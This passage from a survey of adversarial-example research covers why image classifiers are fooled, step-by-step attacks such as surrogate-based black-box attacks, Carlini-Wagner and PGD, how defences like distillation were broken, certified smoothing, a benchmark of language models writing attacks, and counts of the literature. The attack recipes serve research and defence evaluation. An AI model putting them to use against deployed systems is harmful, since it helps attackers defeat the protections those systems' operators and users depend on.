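Researchers can test the linear explanation directly. A network built from rectified linear units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding every point where a straight line through input space crosses between regions. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. They did not, and lines in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack crossed more region boundaries than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this result falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

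This rules out the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the image and its altered copy. A weaker version requires only that the slope stay roughly constant for long enough that the small changes add up. The success of an attack that computes the gradient once and takes one large step is good evidence for the weaker version, but that version doesn't explain why training produces networks that are so sensitive in these directions.

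### Leaving the data manifold

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all arrangements, and researchers often picture that part as a thin curved surface called the data manifold. Training examples all come from this surface, so they barely constrain what a network does away from it. According to this explanation, an attack works by pushing an image off the surface.

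Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this with images whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated letters by shifting, stretching and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts, so they could search for the valid letter closest to any altered image. That letter was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

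Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the surface itself. These existed but were harder to find and involved meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. The researchers treat them as ordinary mistakes that more training data would reduce.

The evidence from other experiments is less clear. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks restricted to an approximation of the manifold succeeded more often than unrestricted attacks off it. Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so some of these "on-manifold" images may have left it. The off-manifold account also does not by itself explain why a tiny step off the manifold can change the label. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that training places the decision boundary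 very close to the image manifold and then bends the boundary slightly around the training images, so each image is only a short distance from the wrong label.

### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data, whereas all the accounts above treat them as a defect in the network. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the attacker's budget. A faint texture that appears mostly in pictures of cats would be useful but not robust. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using this texture, so an attacker can add it to a picture of a dog to make the network label the picture a cat.

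In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then stored the image under that label. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would do worse than chance on the test. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time. The tiny changes must therefore have carried information about real cats and dogs, which the "pockets" account cannot explain.

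This also gives a reason why adversarial examples made for one network can fool others. If fragile patterns are part of the data, separately trained networks will learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool one network. That network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from those images.

The experiment shows that some adversarial examples use predictive features, but others do not. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one network's weights.

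Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that fragile features are less useful than they seem, because they help much less when a network learns without labels.

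### Too many features in too few dimensions

The newest explanations concern the network's internal representations. A layer with 500 outputs can represent more than 500 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

Suppose a network stores the evidence for four classes in two numbers, A minus C and B minus D. This works well if most inputs contain evidence for only one or two classes. Now take an input with 1.0 units of evidence for A and 0.9 for B. The network correctly answers A. An attacker then adds 0.2 units of evidence for C, which lowers the first number to 0.8, and the network answers B. The input still contains more evidence for A than for any other class, and the evidence for B has not changed.

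Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks of this kind and calculated the best attack from the arrangement of the features. Gradient attacks found nearly the same changes. When the network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer between two networks depended on whether their features were arranged alike. The transfer rate was 5% when the training data left the arrangement free, and 98% when correlations in the data forced almost the same arrangement on every network.

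The effect was weaker in image classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues forced a CIFAR-10 network to represent its ten classes in a layer with only two dimensions, overlap between the classes predicted the pattern of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, so most of the attack's structure must have had another source. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary, and that no single explanation covers every case.

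In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated how many dimensions of the input space are filled by the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10 or 20, depending on the measure. They argue that a region filling almost every dimension must come close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

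Salvatore and colleagues' sampling method makes the result harder to interpret. They started from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and adjusted each image only until the network became confident. If a network is easy to fool, each image needs little adjustment, so the samples stay almost as varied as the original noise. A robust network requires larger adjustments, which could lower the measured dimension. The correlation fits their hypothesis, but it might also appear if the vulnerability caused the high measured dimension.

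## 2016 onward: stronger attacks, broken defences and measured robustness

None of the explanations for adversarial examples has led to a complete defence. Researchers have proposed hundreds of partial defences since 2015, and many looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

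### Attacking a model through its labels

Earlier surrogate attacks needed a good supply of realistic data. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, had trained their second network on half of the MNIST training images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed most of that requirement. Their attacker starts with about a hundred images and sees only the label that the target gives each input. The attack builds its own training data:

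1. Collect a few examples of each class, such as ten images of each digit, and choose a type of model suited to the task.
2. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. For each image x, make a new image x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_k(x)), where F_k is the surrogate's output for the label k that the target gave x. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

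The fourth step moves each image in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest, so the next queries are more likely to reveal where the target's output changes. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. The attacker then runs the fast gradient sign method on the finished surrogate and sends the altered images to the target.

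Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on three commercial services that trained models for their customers, using MNIST digits altered with ε = 0.3.

| Service | Starting images | Surrogate | Altered digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 from MNIST | Neural network | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | Neural network | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 from MNIST | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
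| Google | 100 from MNIST | Logistic regression | 88.94% |

The attacks on Amazon and Google took 800 queries each. The surrogate that started from trackpad drawings labelled only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, yet its adversarial examples transferred almost as well as those of the more accurate surrogate. A surrogate can therefore be a poor classifier as long as it resembles the target near the decision boundary.

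The budget was large, almost a third of the brightness range, and the services' models already misclassified between 5% and 8% of unaltered digits. Papernot and colleagues had also created the target models by uploading MNIST to each service. The test was fair because they couldn't see how the services trained the models, but nobody relied on those models as a product. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) draws this distinction for Google. The Prediction API that Papernot and colleagues attacked trains on the customer's data, whereas the later paper attacks Cloud Vision, which Google had already trained on its own large dataset.

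Amazon's model was a logistic regression, a linear classifier, which helps explain why it did so badly. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reports that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, so an attacker does not need to know which kind a service uses.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this period was defensive distillation, from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes how a network turns its scores into probabilities. The last layer computes one score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

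probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all classes j

The temperature T is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation works as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record all its probabilities. An image of a 7, for example, might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same size at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
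4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to produce a smoother classifier, one whose output changes little around each training image. Their test attack changed a few pixels at a time to make the classifier output a chosen label. The defence cut its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

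The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified version of an existing attack broke defensive distillation on MNIST. The attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

The defence had worked by making some numbers too small for the computer to store. A network trained at temperature 100 has to give confident answers after the softmax divides its logits by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. If two logits differ by 1,000, the division reduces the difference to 10 during training, and the weaker class gets a probability of about 0.00005. At temperature 1 the difference stays at 1,000 and the probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a 32-bit number rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss also rounds to zero, so the attack can't use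 it to choose how to change the input. A similar flat region had stopped Biggio and colleagues' attack on neural networks in 2013. An attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 again.

The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the division, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. The method did succeed when Papernot and colleagues applied it to an ordinary surrogate trained on a distilled network's labels. The resulting adversarial examples fooled the distilled network at every temperature tested.

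### The Carlini-Wagner attack

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published a stronger attack that reads the logits directly. To give an image x the wrong label t, its ℓ2 version solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( M(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Here Z_t is the logit of the chosen label and M is the largest logit among the other labels. If Z_t is 4 and M is 7, f is 3, and the attack can lower f by closing the gap. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as Z_t equals M, and from then on the attack only makes the change smaller. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until Z_t exceeds M by 5.

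The formula has the same form as Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 attack but uses a different loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found that the usual choice, cross-entropy, worked poorly. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows exponentially, so no single value of c balances the two terms throughout the search. The difference between logits changes much more evenly.

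Two further details make the attack reliable. It uses binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the wrong label. It also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any w, and searches over w instead of the pixel values.

The attack succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. Against ordinary networks, the average ℓ2 change was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Distilled networks required somewhat larger changes, averaging 2.2 and 0.60 respectively. On an ImageNet classifier, changing each pixel by about one brightness step was enough to cause an error.

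Carlini and Wagner also raised κ, their attack's confidence parameter, to make adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence. The same examples fooled distilled networks, even though they were made without using those networks. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers test every new defence this way.

### Training against the worst case

Defensive distillation had failed although it stopped every attack its designers tried. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

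minimise over θ the average over all (x, y) of [ max of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

θ stands for the network's parameters. The maximisation inside the brackets represents the attack, and the minimisation outside them represents training. If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify it. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method fits the same formula, but estimates the maximum from a single step.

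Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to estimate the maximum more accurately. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit.
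4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

For example, a pixel might have an original brightness of 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient always points towards higher brightness, five steps take it to 107. The sixth takes it to 109, which is outside the budget, so the attack moves it back to 108.

Mądry and colleagues trained the network only on the altered images that PGD produced. This takes a lot of computation, because seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to each update.

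Like any gradient search, PGD can stop short of the true maximum loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several images from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at many different points, but nearly always with about the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks.

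Their CIFAR-10 network had a budget of ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points. On MNIST, a network trained with the defence scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but they thought secure networks were within reach.

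Two of their other findings influenced later work. Networks trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method learned to recognise that method's narrow range of changes, and at large budgets they had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered more than in ordinary training. A small network trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although it could learn the task from unaltered images.

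### Gradient masking

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. The direct attack fooled it 10.12% of the time, and an attack through a surrogate fooled it 38.54%. Full knowledge of a network cannot make an attacker weaker, so the direct attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues called this gradient masking, where the defence removes the useful gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

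In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on designs that hide the gradient in one of three ways.

Some defences include a step with no useful gradient. For example, a filter might round each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. But because the rounded image still looks much like the original, the attacker can run the real filter when computing the network's output and pretend that the filter did nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to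 an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount, so a gradient computed for one size may be useless for the next. To get around this, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws and uses the average to alter the image.

A third group of defences cleans the image through a long chain of repeated computations, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode. The attacker avoids computing a gradient through the chain by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

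Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the budgets the original papers had set. Accuracy fell to 5% or less for five of them and to 9% for a sixth. The seventh kept 55% on MNIST. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the papers had proposed combining theirs with adversarial training.

The two papers whose defences did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, in line with their claim. The other kept 15% against changes about half as large. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training was hard to apply to ImageNet at the time, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

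They also list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker, or even an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.

An attacker who can change pixels without limit can turn every image plain grey, so any remaining accuracy must come from a failure of the attack.

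### Adaptive attacks

After 2018, reviewers increasingly expected designers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. If a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, an attack on the classifier alone may produce images that the detector catches, which makes the defence look strong. An adaptive attacker includes the detector's score in the loss and searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

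In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Carlini (2020) writes in an accompanying essay, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, that all but three of the thirteen papers had already attempted adaptive attacks. Most of the defences failed for the same reasons as earlier ones. They made gradient descent difficult, although some of the designers had argued at length that theirs did not.

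No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An evaluator has to study each defence, work out what it depends on and design an attack to target that.

Carlini blamed incentives as well as technical difficulty. A researcher who had spent six months on a defence gained nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accepted negative results. Each major conference also received 50 to 100 papers on defences, more than the few experts in evaluation could review. He wanted conferences to accept papers with narrower claims, such as protection against a restricted attacker, because claims of strong results against every attacker were usually wrong.

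### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to an input within a stated size limit can alter the label, so its guarantee does not depend on how hard anyone has searched for an attack. Early certificates worked only for small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a method that works for networks of any size.

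The method classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. The noise for each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The most common label then cannot change for any alteration with an ℓ2 norm below:

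R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. About 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof bounds how much an attacker can change the label probabilities by moving the centre of the noise. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, most of the noisy copies still fall in the same region as before. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two labels and the attacker moves straight towards it. The leading label's probability then falls to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This probability is about 74% at r = 0.32. At r = 0.64 both labels have a probability of 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

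Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a cautious lower bound on p_A, which leaves a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. They also trained the network on noisy images, since an ordinary network would misclassify most of them. Their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail the network needs.

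A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the perturbations allowed in most attack papers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. To certify against every such change with σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the same label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies.

An attacker can also exceed the perturbation budget. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues as an attack on certified defences. The attack makes smooth changes that are larger than the certified radius but hard to notice, such as a faint shift in colour, to find an image that receives the wrong label along with a strong certificate. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that nearby images get the same label, not that the label is right.

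### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Certificates cover small changes, so most comparisons between defences still rely on attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress slows. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth uses no gradients and changes random squares of the image, keeping each change that lowers the network's score for the correct label. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

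One of the PGD versions uses a loss that would have revealed the weakness of defensive distillation. The loss divides the difference between the two most relevant logits by another difference between logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflating the logits cannot mask the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell by only about 3 points, to 44%.

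RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks and cannot replace the hand-designed ones that Tramèr and colleagues call for, so RobustBench excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier. Athalye and colleagues had found these same devices in 2018. The organisers can lower a listed model's score if someone finds a stronger attack on it.

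The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 has risen slowly. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached about 71% by adding millions of training images generated by a diffusion model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the record to 73.7% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their network labelled 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with more than 99% for ordinary networks. Seven years after Mądry and colleagues' paper, the best network still failed on about a quarter of the test images under attack.

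Bartoldson and colleagues also studied whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and that getting much beyond 74% by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing. A forecast this far beyond the measured range is uncertain, and a new training method could change it.

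The test itself may account for part of the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network and found that people misclassified some of them too. They estimate that human accuracy under the same attack would be about 90%. Some attacks had changed these small images so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score at this budget would therefore require a network to give some images labels that people would reject.

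### Language models as attackers

Breaking a defence by hand takes an expert days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether large language models can break defences on their own. The model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within the allowed limit. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

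To collect the defences, Carlini and colleagues started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. They used a naive Bayes classifier to pick out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, then GPT-4o to narrow these to 1,652 possible defences. From these, they manually selected 211 papers that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code no longer ran, usually because it depended on outdated software. They were left with 51 working implementations from 46 papers.

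They added 24 textbook implementations from a Google course on evaluating robustness. These also use published defences, but with code rewritten for the course to be short and easy to analyse.

| Model | Textbook defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 | 6 of 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 | 11 of 51 |

The paper is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on real code, and one caption gives 9 of 51. Either way, the model did far better on the textbook versions. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real defences, the number of successes fell at each step:

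| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a single-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a PGD attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures happened at the first step, before the model began its attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Other failures came from gradient masking. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which the software accepts but which gives the attack no useful direction.

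Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the language models might have seen in training. This probably did not inflate the scores much, since giving a model the attack paper did not significantly improve its results. The scores date from March 2025. Language models have since become much better at programming, and many of the failures were ordinary programming problems, so current models would probably break considerably more of the real defences.

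## Counting the surge: what the records of the literature show

In 2017, Biggio and Roli noted that more than 150 papers on adversarial examples had appeared on arXiv in two years. By September 2026, two successive lists of arXiv papers on the subject together had about 16,500 entries. The literature has grown enormously, but estimates of how much and since when depend on what each count includes.

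### Carlini's list and its continuation

Biggio and Roli give their figure in a footnote and do not say how they counted. The footnote is attached to a sentence about proposed countermeasures, so the figure may cover only papers on defences.

Nicholas Carlini kept a fuller record, an unfiltered list of papers on adversarial examples. His reading guide for newcomers to evasion attacks, last updated in November 2019, links to the list and gives its length as "1000+" papers (Carlini, 2018). The list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, in which a research group in Tokyo announced a continuation. Between November 2019 and September 2025, the list therefore gained at most about 182 papers a month on average. In an August 2019 conference talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini put the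 number of papers proposing defences at several hundred (Carlini, 2019).

None of these sources gives yearly figures for 2013 to 2018, when the surge began. If Carlini counted roughly the same kind of paper as Biggio and Roli did, most of the first thousand papers appeared in 2018 and 2019.

Waseda University lists another 2,806 arXiv papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, or about 244 a month, with 226 in August 2026. That monthly average is a third higher than the average for Carlini's list since 2019, but the earlier average includes the slower early years, so the literature may have stopped growing some time before 2025.

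The Waseda group selects papers with a linear classifier that gives each word a weight and was trained on Carlini's entries. The group lists every paper that scores 40% or more, so the list includes some papers that the classifier rates as probably off-topic.

On papers held back from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, meaning that it scores a random paper from Carlini's list higher than a random paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. The AUC does not measure how many unrelated papers pass the 40% cut-off. If 20,000 unrelated papers appeared in a month and 0.5% of them passed, they would add 100 papers to the list, almost half of August's total.

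Many of the lower-scoring papers concern other kinds of attack. Two of the 40 August papers with scores of 90% or more have titles that mention backdoors or poisoning. Seven of the 25 with scores from 60% to 69% have titles that mention poisoning, backdoors, jailbreaks or prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developers tried to prevent, and prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads. The total of 2,806 is therefore higher than the number of new papers on evasion attacks against classifiers.

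Lists also miss papers. Lorenz keeps a list much like Carlini's, *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)*, and warns that he can't guarantee it is complete because there are too many papers.

The Waseda group also maintains a list of papers on the security of physical AI, which covers self-driving cars, drones, robots and other AI-controlled machines. The list goes back to 2013 and sorts papers by type of machine. *SoK* (2022), a review of AI security in autonomous driving, used a narrower definition and found 53 papers, the first from 2017. It describes the growth since then as exponential.

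### Growth by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles on adversarial machine learning by their authors' countries. An article with authors in two countries counts towards both.

| Country | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | World share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 395% | 3,848 | 11.7 | 12% |
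| China | 105% | 8,984 | 25.9 | 27% |
| Australia | 89% | 1,013 | 39.8 | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 23% | 1,405 | 35.0 | 4% |
| United States | −9% | 6,064 | 43.3 | 18% |
| Germany | −13% | 905 | 30.6 | 3% |

These shares imply a world total of about 33,000 articles in six years, more than twice as many as Carlini's list held for all years. ETO also counts articles outside arXiv, and the term "adversarial machine learning" usually includes poisoning and attacks that extract private data from a model.

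American output fell slightly over the period, while China's doubled and India's grew almost fivefold. Nine of the ten institutions with the most articles are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545, and the tenth is in Singapore. American articles have more citations on average, partly because a larger share of the Chinese and Indian articles is recent and has had less time to be cited.

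Companies publish comparatively little. Microsoft has 140 articles, Tencent 128 and Alibaba 125.

### Attack papers and defence papers

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) collected the works cited in 16 systematisation-of-knowledge papers (SoKs), which are reviews that organise the research on a fairly mature subject. After removing duplicates, Zhang classified each of the 1,162 papers by its main contribution and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences.

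Both counts stay low until about 2015. Attack papers pull ahead from about 2016, and the gap is largest in 2021. Both counts fall after 2022, which Zhang attributes mostly to citation lag. A review takes a year or more to research, write and publish, so it cites few papers from the years just before it appears. Waseda's list of 2,806 papers supports this explanation, since it shows no collapse in output.

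The sample covers much more than evasion. It includes papers on membership inference (determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data) and on copying a model by taking physical measurements of the hardware that runs it.

The proportion of attack papers varies widely between conferences.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |
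| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* identified over 400 papers from three years at six leading vision and machine-learning venues. In this direct count, about 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at vision venues. The difference between fields is similar in Zhang's sample, but both shares are lower, with defences making up 51% to 55% of the papers at the three machine-learning conferences in the table and 18% or less at the three vision conferences.

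The two samples cover different years and subjects, but Zhang's method probably also favours attack papers. The five SoKs with the highest ratios of attack to defence papers each review a single kind of attack. One, on black-box attacks, cites more than 34 attack papers for every defence paper. Most of the SoKs that cite more defences review a particular defence, such as certified robustness. The overall ratio of 1.24 attack papers to each defence paper therefore depends partly on which subjects researchers chose to review.

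Zhang thinks attack papers are easier to publish because an attack only has to work once, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against every attack they can think of. Researchers have broken many defences since 2016, which shows how hard that standard is to meet. Zhang points out that companies have little reason to publish the defences they use, so the academic record may undercount defences.

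The imbalance is much larger in autonomous driving. *SoK* reports that 48 of the 53 papers it covers found new attacks and only 8 developed effective new defences.

### Was it just the growth of machine learning?

Machine learning grew quickly after 2014, so the number of papers on adversarial examples would have risen even if their share of the field had stayed constant. Yearly figures for that share would show whether it grew, but none seem to have been published.

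arXiv as a whole grew much more slowly than Carlini's list. It received its millionth paper at the end of 2014 and its two-millionth in early 2022, so its total took about seven years to double. Carlini's list grew about thirteenfold in under six. This comparison flatters the newer subject, because a total that starts near zero multiplies quickly. It also says little about machine learning, which grew faster than arXiv as a whole.

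The evidence on machine learning itself is patchy. *Advances in Machine Learning Research Using Knowledge Graphs* (2024) reports that Chinese papers on machine learning surged after 2014 in CSSCI, an index of social-science journals, so its count mainly measures how far machine learning had spread into other fields. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that papers on AI safety have increased since 2016, with "adversarial" and "attack" among the prominent words in their titles and abstracts. It attributes part of the increase to the spread of deep learning.

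*A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) reports that the number of publications on adversarial learning grew fivefold between 2018 and 2023. It gives no matching figure for machine learning as a whole, so we can't tell whether adversarial learning's share of the field rose. Less than 10% of the publications are about detecting network intrusions, and most of the rest deal with images, audio and video.

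Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 arXiv papers to build their benchmark. About 1.6% looked relevant to adversarial examples, and 0.27% looked like possible defences. These percentages give a rough estimate of the topic's share of the literature, but arXiv received well over a million papers in the ten years they covered, so they probably searched only some subject areas. A single figure for ten years also cannot show a trend.

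### Changing names

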